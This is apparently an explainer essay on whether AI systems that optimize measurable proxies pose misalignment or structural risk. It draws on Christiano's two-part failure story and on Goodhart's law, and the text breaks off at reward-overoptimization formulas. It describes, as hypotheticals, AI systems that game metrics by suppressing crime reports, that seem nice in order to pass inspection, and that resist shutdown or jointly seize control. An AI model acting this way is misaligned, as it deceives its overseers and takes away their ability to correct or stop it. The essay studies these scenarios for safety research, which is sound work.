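# Proxy-optimizing AI economies: misalignment or structural risk?

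## What does it mean to classify an AI risk scenario?

In a proxy-optimizing AI economy, AI systems largely run the economy and the state, and each pursues a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people want. Examples are profit for a company, fewer reported crimes for a police force, and better satisfaction scores for a ministry. Some researchers who study AI risk conclude that if very capable systems push such numbers hard for years, people could gradually lose their say over where society goes, without any revolt by the machines. Researchers disagree about what kind of problem that would be. Some call it misalignment, a fault in what the AI systems pursue. Others call it structural or systemic risk and look for the fault in the incentives of the people and organisations that build, buy and compete with these systems.

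Much of the discussion goes back to two texts. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, described a world in which machine learning makes measurable goals so much easier to pursue that they, rather than human intentions, set society's course. In the essay's second half, AI systems that have come to seek influence take control, possibly in a sudden cascade of failures. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without them, and that as AI replaces human work and thought, people will lose influence over these systems, perhaps eventually irreversibly.

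Christiano gave several pairs of things, one easy to measure and the other hard. It is easier to raise reported life satisfaction than the quality of a life, to increase wealth on paper than real control over resources, and to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime. To illustrate the crime example, suppose a city stops running its own patrols and hires competing security firms, one for each district. AI systems do nearly all of the firms' work, including sending out patrols, watching the cameras, answering residents' calls and writing up incidents. The city pays each firm according to how far reported crime falls in its district, and every year it gives the worst performer's district to a rival.

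At first, burglaries and reports of burglaries both fall. Then burglaries level off while reports keep falling, because the systems have found that a longer complaint form reduces the number of reports. (A commenter on Christiano's essay imagined this trick and thought people would soon see through it.) Having a sympathetic voice tell callers that nothing will come of a complaint works even better. Reports reach a record low, but residents are no safer than when burglaries leveled off.

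### Misaligned systems

An AI system has intent alignment if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it does so badly. Researchers commonly distinguish two ways in which training can produce a system with the wrong goal. In outer misalignment, the system pursues the objective its developers trained it on, but that objective fails to capture what people want. In inner misalignment, the system ends up with a goal other than the objective its developers trained it on.

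*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. The report is the closest thing the field has to an official survey, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. For misspecification, it cites an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often. For misgeneralisation, it cites an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

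Suppose a security firm trains its system to reduce the number of crime reports, and the system does so by whatever means work. This is an outer alignment problem. Suppose instead that reports always dropped in the training data when shops closed early, and the system came to pursue early closing. It would then have an inner alignment problem, as in the coin example, and would keep pushing for early closing even in a district where this had no effect on reports.

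Whether an AI system counts as misaligned depends on whose wishes it is judged against. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms, which may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. Intent alignment considers only what the operator wants. If a manager is happy to see complaints fall by any means, a system that achieves this is intent-aligned, but the residents who phone in have good reason to call it misaligned. Kulveit and colleagues also apply "alignment" to whole economies and states, according to how far these satisfy what humans want. Calling something "misaligned" therefore doesn't make clear whether the writer blames a machine, its owner or the market in which both operate.

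### Structural and systemic risk

Structural risk is harm that comes from how a technology changes incentives and relations among many actors, with no single system or person at fault. The idea comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's Lawfare article *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), published a month before Christiano's essay. At the time, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who both worked in AI governance, objected that these categories cover only the last step in the chain of causes.

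The article's historical example is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. This helped bring on a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. The article also offers a rough test, which is whether the danger would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. It may be more useful to understand the conditions that made a disaster possible, such as the steep slope behind an avalanche, than to know what triggered it.

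AI can change the situation people are in, and their situation can change how they build AI. For instance, AI could make it easier to track another country's hidden nuclear missiles, which would give even a defensive state a reason to escalate early in a crisis. A fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber car in 2018 illustrates the other direction. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that more and better engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained.

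A structural risk can also belong to other categories. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author argue that structure is first of all a perspective. Any risk can have structural causes, including an accident like Uber's, so on their view it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. They do accept that some risks arise mostly from incentives, including the first half of Christiano's story. In a later comment, the co-author was less enthusiastic about classifying risks this way, writing that when things go wrong, the cause is often a mixture of bad intent, incompetence and incentives. If the label depends on which of these was "mostly" responsible, the co-author added, it is unclear what "mostly" means.

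"Systemic risk" is an even looser term, and official documents define it in different ways. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) applied it to risks from the widespread deployment of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to that edition, the category covered labour markets, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, among other topics. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues keep widespread deployment as the defining feature, but their chapter on systemic risks covers only labour markets and human autonomy. A footnote adds that the term has a different meaning in European law.

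Different frameworks can classify the same risk differently. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that providers must always assess under the EU's safety rules for such models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues cover much the same four subjects but list none of them under systemic risks, classifying loss of control as a malfunction and the rest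 as malicious use.

Kulveit and colleagues use "systemic existential risks" in their subtitle to mean risks from pressures across markets, states and culture that no single AI system has to plan. This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structural risk.

An engineer and an economist could each give a true account of the same events behind the fall in the city's crime reports. The engineer would say that the developers wanted safe streets but trained the system on reported crime because that was the number they had. The system became extremely good at lowering reported crime, so the engineer would call this outer misalignment, because the system pursues the objective it was given and that objective was wrong. The economist would say that the city pays for low reports and takes districts away from firms whose figures lag. A firm whose system records crime accurately reports more of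 it than its neighbours and loses its contract. After a few rounds, the remaining firms are the ones whose systems discourage complaints, whatever their engineers intended. The economist would call this a structural risk, because no single firm could have changed the outcome by behaving better.

### What depends on the label

If both accounts can be true, we need a reason to choose between them. Wei Dai, a prolific commenter on AI alignment, raised a version of this issue with Christiano in the comments under the 2019 essay. He had listed five further ways in which AI could go badly. Christiano replied that two were risk factors that would compound his own scenarios, and that the other three were different problems, unrelated to intent alignment. Wei Dai thought some of them should be switched. An economy that ends up under a single AI, because AI systems can merge and so avoid the coordination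 costs that humans face, seemed to him a separate problem. He saw AI propaganda strong enough to drive people effectively insane as an extreme case of Christiano's own worry about measurable goals. He then asked what these categories imply, and whether there is "something we should do differently" depending on where a problem is placed. Christiano did not answer that question in the thread.

How a scenario is classified affects who has to act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that describing a risk as misuse directs attention to a malicious person's motives or access, while describing it as an accident directs attention to an engineer's patience, competence or caution. Outer misalignment is closest to the accident view, which in the city would make the firms' engineers responsible. On a structural view, the responsibility belongs to whoever can change what all the firms do at once. In the city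 this is the council that writes the contracts, and in a whole country it would be legislatures, agencies and courts. No such authority exists between countries, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe regard those cases as the hardest.

The EU uses "systemic risk" differently. Under its rules, as CSET describes them, the company that provides a model must identify, evaluate and mitigate systemic risks, repeating the process until the level of risk is acceptable. If a council called its crime figures a systemic risk, meaning that its own contracts were at fault, it would be using the EU's term for a risk that the model's provider has to address.

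The label also affects which research gets done. People who worry about accidents turn to machine learning scientists and engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to include social scientists and historians too, because they study bad outcomes that nobody necessarily intended. Kulveit and colleagues say their scenario would merit "substantially different" technical research and policy. They call for ways to protect human influence, estimates of how much of it people have already lost, and a better understanding of how large numbers of interacting agents behave at the scale of a civilisation. They do not think methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are sufficient.

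Some funding is already divided along these lines. Bengio and colleagues record that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, awarded up to £4 million in seed grants, of up to £200,000 each, for projects on safeguarding societal systems. A study of cities that buy security based on metrics would easily fit that description, but a project to give one firm's dispatch software a better training objective probably would not, even though both might be prompted by the same drop in reports.

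Classification matters most because it affects which remedy looks sufficient. Suppose one firm accepts the engineer's account and considers the problem solved once it has retrained its system on an independent survey that asks residents whether they have been victims of crime. The city's payments still reward low report counts, so the firm's count rises and it loses its district to a rival at the end of the year. If the council instead accepts the economist's account and pays every firm by the survey, the firms will compete over survey answers, which are also a proxy. A system that learned to talk callers out of complaining may then learn to talk respondents out of reporting crimes in the survey.

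## Why are the two halves of Christiano's 2019 story classified differently?

In Part I of *What failure looks like*, Christiano expected people to keep replacing flawed proxies with better ones, and he expected these repairs to fail in the end. For example, a council might stop paying security firms for low crime reports and pay them based on a survey of residents instead, and its streets may well be safer for some years. In Part II, some AI systems no longer pursue the numbers their developers trained them on and seek influence instead. People end up without control in both parts, and Christiano traced both to the same failure. Yet Whittlestone and her co-author named Part I as an example of a risk that arises mostly from incentives.

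Christiano wrote the essay in response to what he called the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thought failure would probably look different, with AI already in use throughout the economy. In the comments, he said he preferred a "business as usual" version because it lets people separate their doubts about whether there is any risk from their doubts about things that would make it worse, such as a war or very sudden progress. He introduced the two parts as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment".

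### Part I: getting what we can measure

Part I opens with the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for a candidate, Alice. A campaigner can try many messages on Bob and keep the ones that work, or build a good model of his behaviour and search it for what would persuade him. Both methods suit any goal that can be measured soon after acting. They are little use for helping Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because the results come too late to show whether the advice was good. To help him, an adviser has to understand the question and know why the advice should turn out well.

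Organisations already find it easier to pursue what they can measure than what they can't. Christiano argued that machine learning will widen this gap, because a system can try an enormous number of strategies and keep whatever raises the score. People now also steer society by thinking and talking about the future they want. He expected this to matter less and less as reasoning developed through trial and error overtook it.

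Pursuing the proxies serves the aims behind them at first, but later stops doing so. Companies serve their customers while that is most profitable, but eventually the most profitable methods are mostly manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors grow richer and try to use their money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect. Police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints, so citizens feel safer than they are. Legislation seems to address real problems, but eventually it achieves this by making people less able to perceive problems.

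People notice some of this and respond. In the city, officials might discover that one firm's system coaches residents before the survey, and forbid it. They might then forbid the system from sending its patrols only past the homes of people who usually answer surveys. After some years there are too many systems and tricks for officials to follow, so the city buys another AI system to look for manipulation. That system also has to be trained on a proxy, perhaps the number of tricks it catches or the auditors' satisfaction with its work. Christiano described the same process for society as a whole. Repairing the proxies becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people have to use trial and error, again optimizing for something easy to measure. Eventually even large attempts at reform meet resistance from millions of systems that are each pursuing a simple goal.

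There may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people have a vague sense of it, and populist movements push for reform without a clear idea of what to change. A state that sharply slows its adoption of AI falls behind economically and militarily. Well-informed people disagree about whether the situation is bad, since for a while everyone is getting richer. They can also reasonably argue that the AI systems' purposes are not much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Christiano called this outcome "going out with a whimper".

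Tobias Baumann, who commented on the essay, doubted that AI would make any of this worse. He argued that people in organisations already pursue what is easy to measure, and that a system with general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure too. Christiano agreed that AI need not be biased towards measurable goals. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with machine learning, by which people largely mean techniques that try many things and do more of what works. He said that getting past this would in a real sense require "solving alignment". Part I therefore depends on a technical limitation that researchers might remove, which is a reason to treat it as an alignment problem even though it involves companies and ministries. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was more hopeful and somewhat expected the problem to be solved by default, because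 people could use capable AI systems to improve their own reasoning.

### Part II: systems that seek influence

Some things tend to spread because they are good at gaining influence. Christiano's examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Part II describes how machine learning could produce AI systems like these without anybody intending it.

A security firm might train two candidates for its dispatch software. The first has the goal of keeping crime reports low. The second has the goal of gaining as much influence as it can, and it can predict that the firm will discard any candidate with a bad score. Both therefore keep reports low and score well, so the firm can't tell them apart by their scores alone. In a later comment, Christiano gave a similar case of a system whose goal is to have paperclips in the very long run. It could reason that doing well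 in training is the way to get them, and training would then favour it.

Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They might be the more common result, because a wide variety of goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so a system might come to do roughly the right thing while it is still too unsophisticated to score well by seeking influence. If it later became sophisticated without perfectly grasping the intended goal, though, a little more influence-seeking would improve its score just as well as a slightly better grasp of the goal. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

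Such systems would be hard to get rid of. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, then seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. To catch systems that only seem nice, inspectors have to know something the systems don't, and this becomes harder as the systems become smarter than the inspectors. Inspectors would need AI systems of their own, and those could come to seek influence too.

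At first, influence-seeking systems mostly make themselves useful. They earn money for their owners, offer sensible policy advice and try to make people happy. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money, or a law enforcement system begins seizing resources and defending itself when officials try to shut it down. People generally understand that there is a danger, but its size is hard to judge and precautions are expensive, so they may not act without a clear warning. If they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never get that warning from a medium-sized one.

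Eventually society depends so heavily on these systems that it could not recover if many failed together. The systems can then gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expected the failures to begin at a vulnerable moment, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse. This pushes other systems into conditions unlike those in their training, and they begin to fail too, as do many frightened people. Unlike after a normal accident, humanity would be left with powerful influence-seekers that it probably could not remove. Christiano also allowed for a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and find it ignored.

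This correlated failure drew the most doubt. Richard Ngo, who writes about AI alignment, argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should want to police one another. He compared the scenario to all the world's leaders launching coups at the same moment, which would do terrible damage but is unlikely because they have no good way to coordinate. Wei Dai replied that tight coordination might not be needed, since many Chinese commanders became warlords in the same period in the early twentieth century, each for his own reasons. Ngo answered that it depends on how powerful the systems are. A joint takeover seemed difficult to him if each has about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each has as much as a country. When he reread the essay later, he found Part II too vague about whether AI systems would need to control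 armies or infrastructure, and lowered his confidence in it.

### One failure or two

Christiano separated the two parts roughly as alignment researchers now do. In the comments, he described Part I as the case "where our only problem is specifying goals", which is close to the definition of outer misalignment. He wrote that worries about an AI killing everyone should come only from inner alignment failures, in which training produces a system with a goal of its own.

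Christiano did not think that people living through these events could always tell which had happened. He wrote that some of the dramatic failures in Part II may be continuous with the failures in Part I, because there is no clean line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. For example, a law enforcement system might resist when officials try to shut it down. Its goal may still be to keep complaints low, and it may have worked out that they would rise if it were gone. Or it may have sought influence since training and kept complaints low for as long as that helped. The officials would see the same behaviour in both cases. To tell whether the misalignment is outer or inner, someone would have to find out the system's goal, and an influence-seeking system would try to mislead them.

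In a later clarification, which a reader quoted under the essay, Christiano went further and described the catastrophic versions of Part I as a subset or framing of "misaligned power-seeking", which he considered the main way the damage would become permanent. On this view, Part I needs something from Part II to become a catastrophe, so classifying them as separate kinds of risk divides what Christiano regarded as one process.

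### Does Part I end in force?

The researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments that the essay misled people about how its story ends. A Vox article had presented Part I as a future in which humans become irrelevant but not quite extinct. Shulman disagreed, arguing that by then any effective army would consist of machines, and that AI systems with bad goals would control it and take what belongs to humanity.

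Christiano accepted this for Part II. He said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by "influence", and admitted that readers might not think of it. He still didn't want to make robot armies the centre of the story, because he thought humanity would probably fail in some easier way before machines could win a war against a united humanity. Readers who pictured such a war might also conclude that unity would save them, when it would only delay failure.

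For Part I, Christiano didn't regard robot armies as a short-term concern. He thought developers could probably build systems that really do avoid killing people. One simple method would be to have a system take only actions it predicts will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. By the time things went badly wrong, the videos would still look fine, and humans would be unable to understand the situation well enough to see the problem. He worried that people who see the task as stopping AI from killing everyone will be satisfied with solutions he considered totally inadequate.

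Shulman reminded Christiano that he had once described how such a system could cheat by secretly tampering with the camera. Christiano replied that he was describing the most likely failure, and that his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected them to have still solved enough of it to prevent the most blatant failures for a long time. Most ways of corrupting a camera pass through stages that leave hints, and a weaker AI system could spot these and mark the behaviour down. "Eventually this will break down," he wrote, "but it seems quite late."

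Christiano expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the singularity, a period of explosively fast technological change. Although the robot takeover comes late in his story, he agreed with Shulman that it would follow soon after Part I, perhaps within about a year, depending on how early things went wrong. He conceded that this made Part I misleading in one respect, because the period it describes might seem very brief to an onlooker. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) in 2050, he said, nobody may much care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He had concentrated on this period because he thought it contained the last chances to prevent disaster.

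Shulman doubted that the in-between state would last even that long. He thought people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do this would go on to lose nearly everything. He could imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China, for example, while Japan's remained under human control, but he expected one extreme or the other.

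If Christiano was right about the sequence, Part I is peaceful mainly because he ended it early. That would weaken one common reason for classifying the two parts differently, which is that machines seize power in Part II but are given it in Part I. It would also make slow political remedies much less useful, since Part I could be over before a legislature that takes three years to rewrite its contracts has finished.

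### Sorting stories of AI takeover

In 2021 Clarke and Martin proposed a scheme for comparing such stories. They counted a story as an AI takeover if AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards come to make the most consequential decisions about the future. Part I qualifies because this definition doesn't require conflict. They distinguished takeovers by three variables: whether AI capabilities jump or grow step by step, whether one system or many end up in control, and how the systems' goals went wrong.

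Part I and Part II differ in the scheme on alignment. In Part I, the systems pursue natural extensions of the objectives that developers gave them, which is an outer alignment failure. In Part II, training leaves them with unrelated objectives, such as not being shut down, which is an inner alignment failure. The two parts have the same values for speed and number, since in both, capabilities grow step by step and many systems share control. The classic story of a single system that quickly outgrows all opposition differs from both parts on those two variables.

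Clarke and Martin drew practical consequences from this difference. The objectives in Part I are at least somewhat close to what people want, so the systems have to keep the world looking good by many measures. They put the chance that such systems would leave some humans alone, though mostly powerless, at perhaps even. The systems in Part II don't need to keep up appearances once they can stop people from taking back control. Clarke and Martin therefore expected the point of no return to come sooner in Part II. (Christiano published another story in 2021, in which the systems have a cruder objective than in Part I and end up seizing the sensors that report on them.)

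The scheme has no category for structural risk, but competition still plays a part in it. A story about a sudden leap only has to explain why somebody switched on one dangerous system, while a slow story has to explain why thousands of organisations keep installing such systems for years even though some people warn against it. Clarke and Martin thought that competitive pressure, from markets or from rivalry between states, was probably necessary to explain this in Part I. Classifying Part I as outer misalignment describes what is wrong with the systems, but explaining why they are so widespread still requires economics.

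The same is true of Part II, perhaps more so. The researchers who devised the scheme later compared how much competitive pressure each story requires. They concluded that the pressure must be strong in Part II, because organisations keep deploying AI after it has done visible damage. It need not be exceptional in Part I, where there are few disasters to discourage deployment. If the amount of competition decided which risks are structural, Part II would fit the category better than Part I.

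### Why Part I looks structural

Part I involves no betrayal. The city's dispatch system keeps doing what it did on its first day, only better, and the firm, the council and most residents can look up the figures it is trying to improve. In Part II, the system hides its goal from the people who rely on it and turns on them when it gets the chance. A reader of Part II can therefore blame the system, even if its developers were careless in creating it.

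Part I also has few human culprits. A company that stopped manipulating its customers would lose business to one that carried on, and a country that held back would fall behind its neighbours. *Risk Areas*, an online overview of the dangers of advanced AI, classifies a harm as structural if it comes from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems and correcting any single one of them would not have prevented it. Its examples include a gradual loss of human control over political and economic decisions, which is close to a summary of Part I.

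Much of Part I is also familiar. Christiano wrote that in the short term, the forces taking control away from people would look much like companies lobbying against the public interest, or like principal-agent problems. These arise when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose work is hard to check, as shareholders rely on managers. Clarke and Martin remarked that Part I is not a big departure from the present, and that one need only imagine machines in place of today's powerful corporations and states. In a comment on the essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether it described a future catastrophe or current events. It seems odd to blame how developers trained the AI when the story makes nearly as much sense without any AI.

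These distinctions do not separate the two parts cleanly. The definition in *Risk Areas* also fits Part II, because correcting one influence-seeking system among thousands would not prevent the collapse. Christiano also said that his worry about influence-seeking applies whether the trial and error happens in a training run or among engineers who keep adjusting an automated company until it does better. Even if no individual AI system seeks influence for itself, a market can favour companies that are good at gaining it, much as training can favour AI systems that are good at gaining it.

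The remaining difference is what would happen if the competition stopped. If every company and government agreed to stop racing in the middle of Part II, the agreement would come too late, because they would already depend on systems that were working against them and that they couldn't reliably identify. Early in Part I, the same agreement would help a great deal, since everyone could switch off the worst systems and go back to slower methods without falling behind. But if they wanted to keep using AI for policing or investment, they still wouldn't know how to train it on what they care about. Incentives explain why the failure in Part I spreads, but even with perfect incentives, trial and error would still need something to measure, which is the problem Christiano began with.

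Researchers have no agreed procedure for weighing these considerations when they classify risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews earlier classifications and describes their coverage and categorisation of existential and catastrophic risks as "fairly subjective".

### What researchers thought in 2020

By 2020 researchers had proposed several competing stories of AI catastrophe, mostly in blog posts, but it was unclear which ones experts found plausible. That August, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked 135 researchers, including staff at leading AI safety and governance organisations and some independent researchers. Seventy-five (56 per cent) replied. They published a short account of the results, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in June 2021.

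Survey respondents had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and then say how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or an "other" option, had been the cause. They did not estimate how likely such a catastrophe was. The descriptions below are slightly shortened.

| Scenario | What respondents read |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of complete world domination, and the future ends up with very little that we value. |
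| Part II | Multiple AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. Humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future. |
| Part I | AIs pursue easy-to-measure goals instead of those humans care about, and we permanently lose some influence over the future. Cases where "Superintelligence" or Part II also occurs don't count. |
| War | A war between humans, which developments in AI have made worse, causes the catastrophe. It would not have happened without those developments, but its immediate cause is deliberate human action, such as using nuclear or AI-enabled weapons. |
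| Misuse | One or more actors cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI. Misuse in a war that would not have occurred without AI doesn't count. |

The average answers for the five scenarios were very similar, with medians between 10 and 12.5 per cent and means between 15 and 18 per cent. "Other" was highest, with a median of 20 per cent and a mean of 25 per cent. The median respondent gave a total of 50 per cent to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control.

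Individual respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 64 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least three of the options. Individual answers differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the scenario, which is a lot when the means themselves are about that size. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). The similar averages across scenarios therefore reflect a lack of consensus rather than agreement that the scenarios were about equally likely.

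Carlier, Clarke and Schuett advised readers to treat the results cautiously and said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. They regretted naming one scenario after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, since the book describes many scenarios. They also defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read strictly, this definition includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. They meant to include such cases but didn't make this clear, and one respondent recalled being unsure about them. They also acknowledged problems with keeping the scenarios separate.

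These wording problems are serious for Part I. Respondents could count it if humanity permanently lost *some* influence, while Part II required extinction or the loss of *all* influence, so similar estimates for the two did not mean respondents expected similar harm. The rule against overlap, by contrast, could have lowered estimates for Part I, because someone who agreed with Christiano that it would probably lead to an AI takeover within a year or so might have had to record much of that probability under Part II. The survey also had no structural option, so a respondent who blamed competition for the whole process had to choose between a scenario about badly chosen goals and "other".

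## How does pursuing a measurable proxy defeat the purpose behind it?

Christiano's Part I rests on the technical claim that a proxy can closely track what people care about for years, then stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes it hard enough. The measurement gap is the difference between what a proxy records and what people care about, which in the city is the difference between reported crime and actual crime.

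Suppose a security firm has ten units of effort to divide between preventing crime and suppressing reports of it. A unit of prevention, such as extra patrols, lowers both reported and actual crime by 2. A unit of suppression, such as making complaints harder to file, lowers reported crime by 3 but raises actual crime by 1, because burglars learn that nobody follows up. Putting all ten units into prevention lowers both by 20, while putting them all into suppression lowers reported crime by 30 and raises actual crime by 10. Each unit the firm moves from prevention to suppression lowers reported crime by 1 more but leaves actual crime 3 higher.

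A weak optimizer that never discovers suppression will spend all ten units on prevention and look aligned, while a strong one will discover suppression and spend all ten on it. Both have the same objective, so the weak system's good behaviour is no evidence that the objective is safe to give to a strong one. A mix of the two is also hard to spot. With six units on prevention and four on suppression, reports fall by 24 and crime falls by 8. The district is safer, so the council has little reason to investigate.

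### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. This is now called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together.

| Variant | What goes wrong | A case from the city |
|---|---|---|
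| Regressional | Choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. | The firm with the year's lowest count was partly good and partly lucky, and its luck will probably not last. |
| Extremal | Optimization leads into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. | Falling reports usually mean less crime, but when reports reach zero, residents have probably given up calling. |
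| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together, but the link breaks when someone acts on the proxy. | Safe districts make few emergency calls, but disconnecting the phones does not make a district safe. |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal undermines the proxy. | To keep its contract, a firm records burglaries as lost property. |

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they act on, regressional effects seem the easiest to correct because a statistician can estimate the noise and allow for it. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because they appear suddenly, when a system becomes powerful enough to leave the conditions in which anyone has observed the proxy.

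The harm plain error can do depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, where huge errors are extremely rare, Goodhart's law is very weak. If huge errors are common enough, and more common than huge successes, then among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a lower true value. Ordinary miscounting in the city is probably harmless in this sense. But a district where nobody can get through to the police has an enormous error, and it will come first in any ranking by fewest reports.

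The variants don't divide neatly between misalignment and structural risk. Regressional, extremal and causal effects can arise when one well-meaning firm trains one system on a poor measure. Adversarial effects require someone who gains from a false reading, so they also involve contracts and competition. A longer complaint form could be misalignment or structural risk, depending on whether the firm's system produced it by accident or the firm wanted to mislead the council.

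### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it omits something. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a human who can change the world only through a robot. The human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The human gives the robot a proxy that counts only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then improves the world by that measure, step by step, until the resource limits allow no further improvement.

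If the world settles into a stable state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. As long as one is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy measures, and score higher, so the world has not yet settled.

This may be tolerable if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which it isn't. It assumes that for every level of human utility u, however low, the possible states of the world with utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that if the robot changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, a robot optimizing any incomplete proxy that rises with each attribute it counts will eventually push utility below u, whatever algorithm it uses, provided that at least one omitted attribute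 can fall far enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, some incomplete proxy avoids this outcome. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the condition.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximizing the proxy instead raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The unlimited losses in the theorem occur only if an omitted attribute can fall far below zero.

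The model assumes that the human never changes the proxy and that the robot pursues it to the end. It also assumes that the counted attributes are measured correctly, whereas the city miscounts what it cares about. The model still fits the city's problem if we treat residents' ability to report a crime as an attribute that the contract leaves out and that the firm sacrifices to improve the count.

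In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in human workers, where an employee divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. If the tasks compete for effort, stronger rewards for the measurable task draw effort away from the other one. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, has a reason to neglect pupils' curiosity and manners. When both tasks matter, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even if it could easily reward the measurable one. But a fixed wage works only if the employee will do some of the unmeasured work anyway, out of interest or professional pride. An AI system that learned the job only from its score may do none of that unmeasured work.

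### Measuring over-optimization

Theorems like these don't show how quickly a proxy fails in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) produced what became the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 family. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to study this would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the "gold" standard. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained to imitate its choices and served as proxies.

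They then optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. These curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

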